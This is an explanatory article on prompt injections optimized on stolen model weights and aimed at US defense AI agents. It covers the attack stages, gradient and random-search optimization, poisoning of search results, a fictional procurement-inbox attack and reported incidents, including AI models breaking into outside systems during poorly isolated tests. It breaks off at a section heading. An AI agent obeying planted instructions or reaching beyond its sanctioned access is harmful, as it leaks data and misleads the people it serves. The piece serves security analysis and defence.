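# Prompt injections optimized on a stolen model and used against government AI agents

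## What is a prompt injection, and what would a stolen copy of the model change?

A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. Chatbots are vulnerable too, but more is at stake with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, send mail or change records in several steps. Government and defense offices now run these agents on material that outsiders write, such as emails, submitted documents and web pages. If an outsider plants an instruction in that material, the agent may carry it out.

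An attacker can write the instruction by hand and test it on a public product that uses the same model. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could instead run it in private and have a computer search for the wording that model is most likely to follow. The result is an optimized injection. There is no public record of anyone doing this to a government agent, though researchers have studied the separate steps.

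### How an agent takes in text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, gives an average of about four tokens for every three words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

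Those probabilities depend on the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Developers produce them by training the model on enormous datasets, and after training the weights are an ordinary computer file. RAND put the size of that file in the terabytes for the most capable models of 2024. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) describe the usual pattern in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The agent starts with a system message, which sets its role and lists its tools, and then gets a task from the user. The model writes some reasoning, then a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as open a calendar entry or send an email. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the conversation.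 The model then continues, and these steps repeat until the task is finished.

Prompt injection is possible because software joins the system message, the user's request and the text that a tool has fetched into one long sequence of tokens. It puts a short marker in front of each part to label its role as system, user or tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model's architecture doesn't separate them, and the same attention mechanism (the calculation that relates each token to the others) handles an order from the user and a sentence in a stranger's email. Any priority the model gives to the system message comes from its training. But developers also train models to follow instructions in general, so a model is likely to follow them wherever they come from.

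In one test case from Hofer and colleagues, a user asks the agent who else is coming to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar entry, finds an attacker's instruction to email a certain address, and sends the email. An optimized injection may look like garbage or like office mail to a human reader, and they found one of each that worked in this case on the same small open model. One search method wrapped a plainly worded request in a jumble of word fragments. The other produced a fluent message that posed as an urgent order from an administrator.

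### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect ones

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different aims, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the application's instructions, for instance to make it do a job its operator never intended. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places a malicious instruction in something the agent reads while carrying out an honest user's ordinary request.

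In an indirect injection, the attacker often asks for something the agent does all day, such as sending an email or moving a file. The defenses that make a model refuse to help with dangerous chemistry don't address these routine requests. The only thing wrong with the instruction is who wrote it, and the model has to infer that from a sequence of tokens in which only labels mark the author.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that strangers can remotely prompt a model through an application that fetches web pages or reads email. Until then, people had assumed that the attacker would be the person prompting the model directly. Greshake and colleagues compared processing fetched text to running code from an unknown source. They tested the attack on Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant, on code-completion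 engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. Bing's assistant had a sidebar in the Edge browser that could read the user's open page, and instructions on the page worked even when the user couldn't see them.

Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can put the text where a search will find it, such as on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository. The attacker can also send it in an email that an assistant or an automated spam filter will process. Some injections depend on a careless user who copies text from the attacker's page and pastes it into the chat. Others begin with a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. They also described an assistant that reads an instruction in one email, collects personal data and mails it out. Injections can also spread like a worm, because an assistant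 that reads mail can usually send it.

These attacks took little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model, as Greshake and colleagues stressed. Attackers have injected prompts without stolen weights and will continue to, so it is hard to treat stolen weights as the core of the problem. How much a stolen copy helps an attacker depends on how much better an optimized string works than a handwritten one, especially against newer models that developers have trained to ignore handwritten injections.

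### From theft to a hijacked agent

The attack would run in four stages.

1. The adversary steals the weights, either from the developer or from another organization that runs the model on its own premises.
2. On private hardware, the adversary puts the copy inside an imitation of the target agent and searches for a string that makes the model issue the tool call the adversary wants.
3. The adversary places the string where the real agent will read it, such as an email, an attachment, a web page or a form.
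4. A user gives the agent a normal task. The agent comes across the planted text along the way and acts on it.

Until the agent acts, the only trace on the target's side is a message or document that arrived in the usual way. The techniques involved are standard enough to have entries in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit, still updates. Under "Full AI Model Access", MITRE describes an adversary who takes a model away to craft and check attacks offline, "where it is hard to detect their behavior". The adversary can confirm on the copy that an attack works and then choose when to use it, and the same attack may work against many devices that run the model.

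RAND considered it feasible for a leading state to steal a model's weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts from national security, the security industry and the AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from software vulnerabilities and bribery to an armed break-in. They then defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop. The fifth should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and in 2024 they wrote that it was not yet possible to achieve. They also did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts disagreed most about defending against the most capable states. Some thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top states. *Securing AI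 Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, keeps the same scale for weights and notes that defenders have one advantage, because weights can be kept on a few secured servers while know-how is spread over people and documents. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the incentive to steal weights is growing as models become more powerful and more expensive.

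### What the copy gives the adversary

A little notation helps here. Hofer and colleagues divide what the model reads into two parts. One part, $x_{\text{fixed}}$, contains the system prompt, the user's request and the definitions of the tools. The other, $x_{\text{adv}}$, consists of the tokens that the attacker controls. A function $C$ puts the second inside the first, for example in the body of an email that the agent opens. The attacker wants to make this probability large:

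$$P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the output that leads to the unauthorized action, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. Stealing the model means obtaining $\theta$.

An adversary who has $\theta$ can compute the probability for any wording and any assumed context. They can compute its gradient too, which shows roughly how changing a given token would shift the probability, and therefore which changes are worth trying next. They can also inspect the model's internal states, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Security researchers call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, which only allows someone to send inputs and see outputs.

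Gradients may not be the most useful thing an attacker gets from a stolen model. MITRE writes that inputs optimized with full access to a model are the most effective against it, and that black-box attacks generally do worse and need more queries. But it lists both techniques under predictive AI, a category that includes image classifiers, and it isn't obvious that the ranking carries over to agents. When Hofer and colleagues compared one method of each type on small open models, the black-box method did clearly better.

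The copy is still useful despite that result, because a thief can also run black-box methods on it, under much better conditions than an ordinary customer has. The protections RAND recommends to developers include monitoring for malicious queries, blocking them, and limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, but none of these works on a copy running on someone else's machines. The provider can notice and learn from each failed attempt on the live service, but it doesn't see the attempts that fail offline.

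Nobody counts the trials an adversary runs on a stolen copy, but they still take computing power, which would cost little by the standards of a state. In 2024 RAND cited an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a frontier model. At that price, a hundred thousand attempts of ten thousand tokens each would cost about $5,000. This is only a rough estimate, because computing gradients costs more than running the model, and newer models may be cheaper or more expensive. The adversary would also need to know the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from them.

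MITRE notes that many applications run on the same few commercial models and share their weaknesses. An attacker without a stolen copy can therefore look for a weakness through the developer's paid interface, then attack an application that uses the same model. A stolen copy should be compared with this paid access, where the attacker has a working model to practice on but pays for each query, may lose the account and has to assume that someone is watching.

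The idea of using a stolen model against its owner is older than AI agents. The trade outlet SecurityWeek gave the example of a criminal who steals the weights of a bank's fraud detector and could then study how it recognizes fraud and learn to get past it. SecurityWeek also pointed out that a skilled intruder can copy the model file and leave the original untouched, so the owner may never find out.

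### What the copy does not give

The other half of the expression, $x_{\text{fixed}}$, stays with the government office. The weights don't contain the system prompt the office wrote for its agent or the list of tools it connected. They don't show which filters check incoming text or outgoing actions, or what a user will ask for on the day the agent opens the planted email. They also don't contain the office's current files. The adversary needs the agent to fetch those, and the attack is designed to make it do so.

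In their experiments, Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's full design, including the prompt templates and the exact format of its tool calls. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should be designed as though the enemy already knows how it works. The rule is sensible for a defender, but it means that their attacker knows more than someone who has stolen only the weights. Such a thief would have to guess the rest or learn it from procurement documents, an insider or a second break-in.

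Hofer and colleagues distinguish access to the model from knowledge of the situation. An attacker who knows the exact task, the file names and the recipients can tailor a string to that one case. An attacker who doesn't can optimize a single string, called a universal injection, over many plausible tasks and hope that it also works on the real one. By the time the model reads the planted text, its context already holds the tool definitions and whatever else the agent has looked up, so the injection doesn't have to include these details and only has to steer the model into using them. Whether this is enough in practice depends on how closely the attacker's imitation of the deployment resembles the real one, and on whether the deployed model is still the one that was copied.

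### What is documented and what is hypothetical

As of early October 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, and no public case of anyone optimizing an injection on stolen weights and using it against a deployed agent, governmental or otherwise. Those parts of the scenario are hypothetical. Handwritten indirect injections have been documented against real products, and optimized ones have been documented in the laboratory.

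RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second. The first was Meta's language model in early 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. But a leak is public, so the developer and every office that uses the model know about it. The scenario here assumes a theft that stays secret, or at least one after which the office keeps using the same model.

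The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes other kinds of theft. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its designs, and a former Google employee faced charges in 2024 over stolen AI trade secrets. The piece says China might use stolen models to strengthen its military and its hackers, speed up its own research, and make cheaper copies to sell. It does not list attacking the agents that run on those same models. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI as part of security testing and reached private code. Code is not weights, but the episode suggests that a small team with a good model may be able to get past a leading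 laboratory's outer defenses.

The closest case to the whole sequence is an exercise by a Microsoft red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The team entered the network with a valid account, copied a machine-learning model and its training data, and prepared inputs offline to evade the model. It then tried them on the live service. The exercise shows that theft followed by offline preparation is practical, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection because the target was not a language-model agent. In the 2026 edition of its catalogue, MITRE rates full model access, white-box optimization and indirect prompt injection as "Demonstrated", and gives direct prompt injection the stronger rating of "Realized".

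The lack of a known case offers little reassurance. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Breaches can also go unnoticed for months even when the attacker isn't trying to hide. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's own models broke into outside organizations during badly isolated security tests, in some cases as early as April 2026. The company learned of the breaches only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI led it to audit its tests. Gregory Allen, a former director at the Defense Department's AI center, said Anthropic had found the hacks "because they started looking for them". Anthropic had records of its tests to check, but only the thief would have records of a search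 for injections on a stolen copy.

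## Which government agents read text from outsiders, and what could a hijacked one do?

The attack needs an agent that reads something an outsider wrote, and the US Defense Department has many candidates. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives its staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It later added a tool for building agents on those models. (Official pages use the name Department of War, which the Trump administration prefers, although only Congress can change the legal name.)

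### Models and agents at the Pentagon

GenAI.mil started with Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. At the end of August 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons ended that plan. All three models on the site are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

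About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used GenAI.mil, and roughly half a million use it almost every day, according to figures James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, gave in September (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. Mazol's total may have been out of date, because Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, was already quoting 1.7 million in the summer.

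The number of agents is less clear. In April DefenseScoop (2026) quoted an official who said that personnel had built 100,000 of them. On June 26 Stanley's office, CDAO (2026), wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Within days Stanley himself put the number at more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The counts may differ because one includes abandoned agents. None of the counts shows how many agents read outside text, and many of the agents may be little more than a saved prompt with some files attached.

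The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes a tool that lets any employee build an AI assistant without programming. The assistant can perform multi-step tasks, draw on various data sources and be shared immediately with the employee's team. The person who decides what an agent reads may therefore know nothing about prompt injection, and the colleagues who use it may not know what it reads. Agent Designer is for unclassified work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Public Sector Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil*. ChatGPT Mil, also for unclassified work, has a similar feature called custom GPTs. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) made "Enterprise Agents" one of seven priority projects, aiming to change how its offices work.

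The department also uses commercial models for classified work, but outside GenAI.mil, its Level 5 site. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to switch suppliers for that work. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Edwards relays a claim that GenAI.mil already hosted tools from OpenAI and others at Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. That was in July, before ChatGPT joined the site, so the claim probably refers to other contracts.

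Another of the seven projects, Agent Network, is closer to combat. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department is building Agent Network with three regional commands and companies including Palantir. It says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It doesn't name the models behind the agents or the networks they run on.

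The military is also giving agents security work. In October, Army Cyber Command said it was building a workforce of agents to operate, defend and attack networks (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). Its commander said a human checks all the work for now, and that the command will give agents more autonomy as they prove themselves. The same month, the Pentagon announced a pilot that uses AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

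None of these figures covers civilian agencies or the states, but some of the Pentagon's agents also serve civilian offices. A military team worked with FBI and Coast Guard personnel to build one for the White House's World Cup task force. It cut the time needed for an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

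### How outside text gets in

Email is the easiest way for an attacker to reach an agent. If an office has an agent process every incoming message, the attacker needs only the address. Web forms and document-upload pages give similar access, since the sender decides what the agent sees and roughly when.

Web pages give the attacker less control. The Department of War says that Gemini for Government checks its answers against Google Search, so an attacker would need a page that ranks highly for a question somebody at the Pentagon asks. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the model works from cached results, or stored copies of pages, and some service members worried that these could corrupt its answers. A cached page still contains whatever an attacker had put there when Google copied it. An agent that follows links is easier to attack, because an email can send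 it straight to the right page.

The agent may also search a collection of documents. In June, CDAO began moving a library of more than 50,000 defense policy documents into GenAI.mil so its models could search them. Outsiders don't write defense policy, so planting an injection in that library would probably take an insider or a break-in. The Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a similarly controlled set of approved documents. A mailbox is much more exposed, as is a shared drive where staff save files from suppliers and the public.

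Even in an open collection, the planted document has to come up in the agent's search. An agent that searches ten thousand emails reads only a few of them. Until recently, most experiments on indirect injection skipped this problem. For example, researchers told the agent to open the latest email and made sure it was the malicious one.

### Getting past the search

Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would ever pick out a planted text when users asked ordinary questions. The systems they studied search by meaning. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each document into a long list of numbers, or vector, and does the same with the user's question. The software then compares the vectors by the angle between them:

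$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The software hands the highest-scoring documents to the language model. Chang and colleagues used the top five. If $E$ is the embedding model, $q$ the question, $p$ the planted text and $D_5$ the genuine document that would otherwise come fifth, the planted text gets in when

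$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(p)\big) > \text{sim}\big(E(q),E(D_5)\big)$$

The test covered 11 public collections, ranging from about 26,000 scientific papers to 8.8 million web passages. For each of 100 questions per collection, researchers planted one malicious text telling the model to ignore everything else and answer "Yes". Without further work, the search never returned these texts. That makes sense, because a text about ignoring other information has little in common with a question about taxes or medicine.

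Copying the user's question to the front of the text helped, but not reliably. In a collection of arguments, the search still returned the text only about 20% of the time. A short prefix optimized by a program worked better. The program tried batches of random tokens, used the embedding model to score how close each one brought the text to the question, and drew the next batch mostly from the best performers. In seven of the 11 collections, five to ten of these tokens got the text into the top five almost every time. In the harder collections, about 15 tokens usually raised the success rate above 80%.

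The attack's success depended on how many good answers the collection already contained, and the collection's size made no visible difference. In the collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An office with hundreds of documents on a subject is therefore harder to attack on that subject than one with three.

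The search for a prefix needed only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and cost as little as 21 cents per question. A stolen language model would not help here, because the embedding model is separate. The attacker does need to know, or guess well, which embedding model the office uses. Prefixes that Chang and colleagues optimized on seven other embedding models worked on OpenAI's no more than 30% of the time, although prefixes optimized on OpenAI's worked fairly well on most of the others.

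They also tried defenses at the search stage. Rewording the user's question before searching lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and the attacker could recover that loss by optimizing against several wordings at once. Screening for unnatural text caught the prefixes at first, but repeating the malicious text defeated it.

In these tests, the attacker optimized each text for a question they already knew, but a real attacker would have to guess what an office's staff will ask. Chang and colleagues also didn't test systems that combine search by meaning with keyword search, or systems that use another model to re-rank the results. Many commercial products do one or the other, and the attack may work less well against them.

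### What a planted email did to an office agent

Chang and colleagues then built an agent closer to an office assistant. It had the mailbox of an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails are public, and tools to search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run programs. They wrote ten questions the employee might ask and planted one malicious email for each. They ran the agent on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, older OpenAI models, so the success rates may not hold for current ones.

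Getting the email into the search results was easier here than in the large collections. Copying the user's question into the email was enough in four of the five tasks, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching. The best version of the attack got the GPT-4o agent to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts 98% of the time, but the agent complied in only 2% of trials when the email asked it to run a program that would steal login keys. The agent seems to have resisted requests that looked like malicious code but not requests to send mail.

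That caution disappeared when Chang and colleagues divided the work among several agents. One agent searched the mail, another wrote or ran code, and a coordinator passed tasks between them. The key theft then succeeded in 80% of trials with GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never saw the email or the user's question, only a request from another agent, which it treated as legitimate. If they are right, this matters for the Pentagon, which describes Agent Network as an interoperable network of agents.

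An email alone can also be enough to get data out of a commercial product. Chang and colleagues point to EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. Ordinary offices use assistants like Copilot, and the attacker needed no account inside the organization. EchoLeak doesn't show that an optimized injection would do better than a handwritten one.

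### Leaks, unauthorized actions and slanted summaries

A hijacked agent could leak data, take an unauthorized action, or give its user a slanted summary. It would need different permissions to do each of these, and an office would notice each in a different way.

To leak data, an agent needs access to something secret and a way to send it out. It could send the data in an email or include it in a web address it requests. An agent could also leak conclusions drawn from several files. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. If someone asked it which units would have trouble over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment of military weaknesses that no document contained. A hijacked agent with the same access could produce that assessment for an attacker.

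An agent may have leaked defense data without any known attack, though the report is disputed. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor had connected a personal coding agent to a system on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent ran for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. That website had a known flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into coding agents, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If the report is accurate, an agent with administrator rights could send data out of a defense network, and an attacker could have used an injection to exploit the same route.

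Unauthorized actions include deleting files, changing records, approving requests and sending messages in the user's name. The attacker may benefit from these actions without receiving any data. For example, an agent on an Army network might be able to close a security alert, which would help an intruder. Intruders can also write some of what such an agent reads, because they partly control the file names and error messages on a compromised machine.

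A hijacked agent can write the summary its user asked for but slant it the way the attacker wants. It might leave out a warning, describe a weak source as reliable or list the attacker's preferred option first. The agent needs no special permission for this, since most office agents are meant to read and describe documents.

The evidence that injections can slant summaries is mixed. When Chang and colleagues planted their instruction to answer "Yes", small open models followed it in 10% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. But the GPT-4o mail agent gave the attacker's answer in at most 16% of trials, far less often than it sent phishing links. The instruction was crude, and a one-word answer would look odd to a user who had asked for a summary. They didn't test a subtler instruction, such as one to mention one supplier's delays and omit another's, so it might work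 better or worse.

### What an isolated network prevents

The Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, SIPRNet and JWICS, are air-gapped. They have no connection to outside networks, so an agent there can't email a foreign intelligence service or request a page from its server. A hijacked agent might still move data to a place on the same network where someone with a lower clearance could read it. The Pentagon's pilot program on classification suggests another route. If an agent helps decide how secret a document is, an injection might cause it to choose too low a level, and the document could later leave the network through normal channels. Both routes are slow and unreliable, and the attacker would probably need an insider to collect the data.

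Isolation does much less against slanted summaries, because the summary only has to reach the agent's own user. The planted text still has to enter the network, but classified networks hold a lot of material that outsiders wrote. Analysts bring in foreign news, intercepted messages and captured documents, and an adversary who expects its messages to be intercepted can put any text in them. A commander may then receive a list of options that the adversary has influenced, even though the network has no connection to the adversary. Protection against unauthorized actions falls in between, because the agent can still change records inside the network but can't affect anything outside it.

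An attacker targeting an agent on an isolated network may get only one attempt and never learn whether it worked, so practicing offline on a stolen copy of the model would be most useful there.

### A fictional case: the procurement inbox

Suppose a Navy depot wants to buy 400 replacement pumps. It publishes a call for bids and sets up an agent to handle the inbox. The agent sorts incoming mail, files the bids, answers routine questions and writes a morning summary for the contracting officer. The depot is invented, but OpenAI lists drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials among the intended uses of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

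One of the bidders is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Its bid looks normal, except for a paragraph in the technical appendix that the service optimized on a stolen copy of the model. The depot can't refuse to read the bid, since the inbox exists to take offers from companies it doesn't know. The call for bids also lists the item, the deadline and the criteria for judging offers. The attacker couldn't learn these from the weights, and can use them to guess what the officer will ask the agent. The harm the paragraph can do depends on the permissions the depot has granted the agent.

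| Permission | Why the depot grants it | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming mail and attachments | To sort bids from questions | The planted text reaches the model, but reading it does no harm by itself |
| Search the shared contract files | To compare bids with earlier purchases | The agent gathers rival bids and technical drawings, which leak if it also has a way to send them |
| Send mail from the depot's address | To confirm receipt and answer questions | Rival bids go to the attacker, or suppliers get a phishing link from a genuine Navy address |
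| Open web links | To check a supplier's details | Data leaves in the address of a web request, or a page supplies further instructions |
| Edit the bid-tracking record | To log what has arrived | The agent marks a rival's bid as late or withdrawn, and nobody evaluates it |
| Write the morning summary | To save the officer's time | The officer gives the contract to the front company, and its pumps go into Navy ships |

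A hijacked agent can leak the rival bids only if it can both search the contract files and send information out, by mail or by opening links. An agent that can send mail but sees only the message it is processing has access to little worth stealing, though it could still send phishing links. Making a false entry in the tracking record takes only one permission, but the rival may discover the entry when it asks what happened to its bid.

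The depot can't remove the last permission without losing most of what it wanted the agent for. The logs wouldn't show anything unusual, because the agent would have read the bids and written a summary, as it does every morning. If the summary called a rival's pump unreliable, the claim would look like an ordinary mistake, and the officer would catch it only by reading that bid. The attacker wouldn't need the agent to report back, because the government normally announces who has won a contract.

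## How is an injection string optimized on a copy of the model?

Suppose the intelligence service behind the pump bid has written a paragraph telling the depot's agent to recommend the front company, but the agent running on the stolen copy ignores it. The service can use a program to do most of the search for better wording. The program proposes changes, measures how close each version comes to working, keeps the best and repeats the process. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop like this as the structure shared by most attacks that adapt to their target. The methods differ in how they propose changes and measure progress, and most can run without the model's weights.

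### Measuring a near miss

To score candidate wordings, the attacker picks a target response, $y^{*}$, that the agent would write if it were about to do what the attacker wants. The program then searches for the attacker's tokens, $x_{\text{adv}}$, that maximize the probability of that response, $P_\theta(y^{*}\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},x_{\text{adv}}))$.

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is usually tiny. Programs therefore take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign. For a target of $m$ tokens, this gives the loss:

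$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}})=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_\theta\big(y^{*}_j\mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},x_{\text{adv}}),\,y^{*}_1,\dots,y^{*}_{j-1}\big)$$

A lower loss means the model is more likely to write the target response. Suppose that response has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The loss is then 11.5, and the model would write the full response about once in 100,000 tries. If better wording raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.53, and the model writes the full response 59% of the time.

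The loss shows progress long before the attack works. A change that doubles the chance of the response, from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000, lowers the loss from 11.5 to 10.8, so the program keeps it. A customer who sees only the model's replies would see almost only failures with both versions, and would need hundreds of thousands of tries to tell them apart. Someone with the weights can compare them by running the model once on each.

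The target response is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues used a sentence in which the agent announces the action, because they considered the format of the tool call itself too long and too easy to break. But an agent can announce that it will send an email and then get the address wrong, or stop to ask the user. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, call this mismatch the objective gap. It is probably wider for injections than for jailbreaks, because the agent has to make one particular call with the right details. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a more compliant model won't necessarily make the right call.

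Reasoning models add another difficulty because they write out a line of thought before they answer, and it varies from one run to the next. The loss above assumes that the response directly follows the input, so an attacker would have to average over many lines of thought or measure progress some other way.

### One string for many tasks

To make a universal injection, the service can write a few dozen requests that the contracting officer might plausibly make, such as comparing prices or listing missing documents, and look for one string that works across all of them. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss for request number $i$, with its own context and its own target response, the universal version of the problem for $k$ requests is

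$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*}=\arg\min_{x_{\text{adv}}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}_i(x_{\text{adv}})$$

Hofer and colleagues state the problem as maximizing a sum of probabilities, but their gradient program minimizes the average loss, which can favor a different string. For example, one string might work 99% of the time on one task and 0.1% on another, while a second string works 40% of the time on both. The first has the higher sum of probabilities, but the second has a much lower total loss (1.8 against 6.9) because the logarithm in the loss heavily penalizes near-certain failure on any task. Minimizing the loss therefore tends to produce strings that have some chance of working on every task.

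Hofer and colleagues ran their searches in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated office, banking, travel and chat systems. They optimized each universal string over 18 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's request. They optimized only the wrapper around a plainly worded request, so an attacker could reuse it with different requests. On the small model they optimized against, the universal strings worked about as often as strings tailored to a single task. If this also holds for larger models, the service loses little by not knowing the officer's question.

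### Swapping tokens with gradients

The best-known way to lower the loss is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues developed for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They added a string of meaningless tokens to a forbidden question and optimized the string until the model was likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A model that began this way usually went on to answer the question. Other researchers later adapted the method to prompt injection.

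GCG starts with an arbitrary string and repeats four steps.

1. It computes the gradient of the loss, which gives an estimate of how much each possible one-token swap would help.
2. It picks a batch of swaps at random from those that look promising.
3. It runs the model on each resulting string and calculates the exact loss.
4. It keeps the string with the lowest loss and returns to the first step.

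A gradient normally describes the effect of a small change in a number, and tokens aren't numbers. GCG gets around this by representing each token as a list as long as the model's vocabulary, with a 1 in the place of the current token and 0 everywhere else. The gradient then has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. If $g_{i,b}$ is the entry for token $b$ at position $i$, replacing the current token $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by roughly

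$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_{i,b}-g_{i,a}$$

With 30 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000, one gradient calculation gives estimates for three million swaps, while testing them all would take three million runs of the model. But the estimates are crude, because a gradient is only accurate for small changes and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG checks a batch of swaps exactly before it keeps one.

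GCG builds on older methods such as AutoPrompt, which also used gradients to suggest swaps but chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG tests swaps across all positions. When Zou and colleagues compared the two on a small open model, GCG got the model to produce the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

The program tests very few of the possible strings. Thirty free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow $100{,}000^{30}=10^{150}$ different strings. Hofer and colleagues gave GCG 30 free tokens and ran it for 800 steps with 256 candidates each, or about 205,000 tests. A search this small can succeed only if a vast number of different strings work and small improvements lead toward some of them. Blocking the string an attacker found therefore does little, because another search will probably find another that works.

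### Do the gradients help?

The evidence suggests that gradients contribute little to the search. They are the only part of this process that requires the model's weights, so being able to compute them may give a thief little advantage over an ordinary customer. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss fell at almost the same rate whether or not the search used gradients to choose its swaps. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient suggestions with random ones, the resulting injections worked at least as often. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on the text directly.

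The random version still needs step three, in which the program calculates the exact loss of each candidate. This requires the probabilities the model assigns to the target tokens, but not the weights. RAILS, a jailbreak method by Nurlanov and colleagues, works this way. It changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that raise the probability of the target, without ever computing a gradient. It then tries several of the best strings it found, which partly makes up for the objective gap. An ordinary customer could use such a method only if the provider revealed the model's token probabilities, which someone running a stolen copy always has.

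Attackers can also use the weights more effectively than GCG does. Pandya and colleagues later optimized the model's internal attention instead of its output, and other researchers have used versions of a model saved partway through training. So the weak results for gradients apply to GCG's loss and don't show that white-box access is useless.

### Letting a language model write the injection

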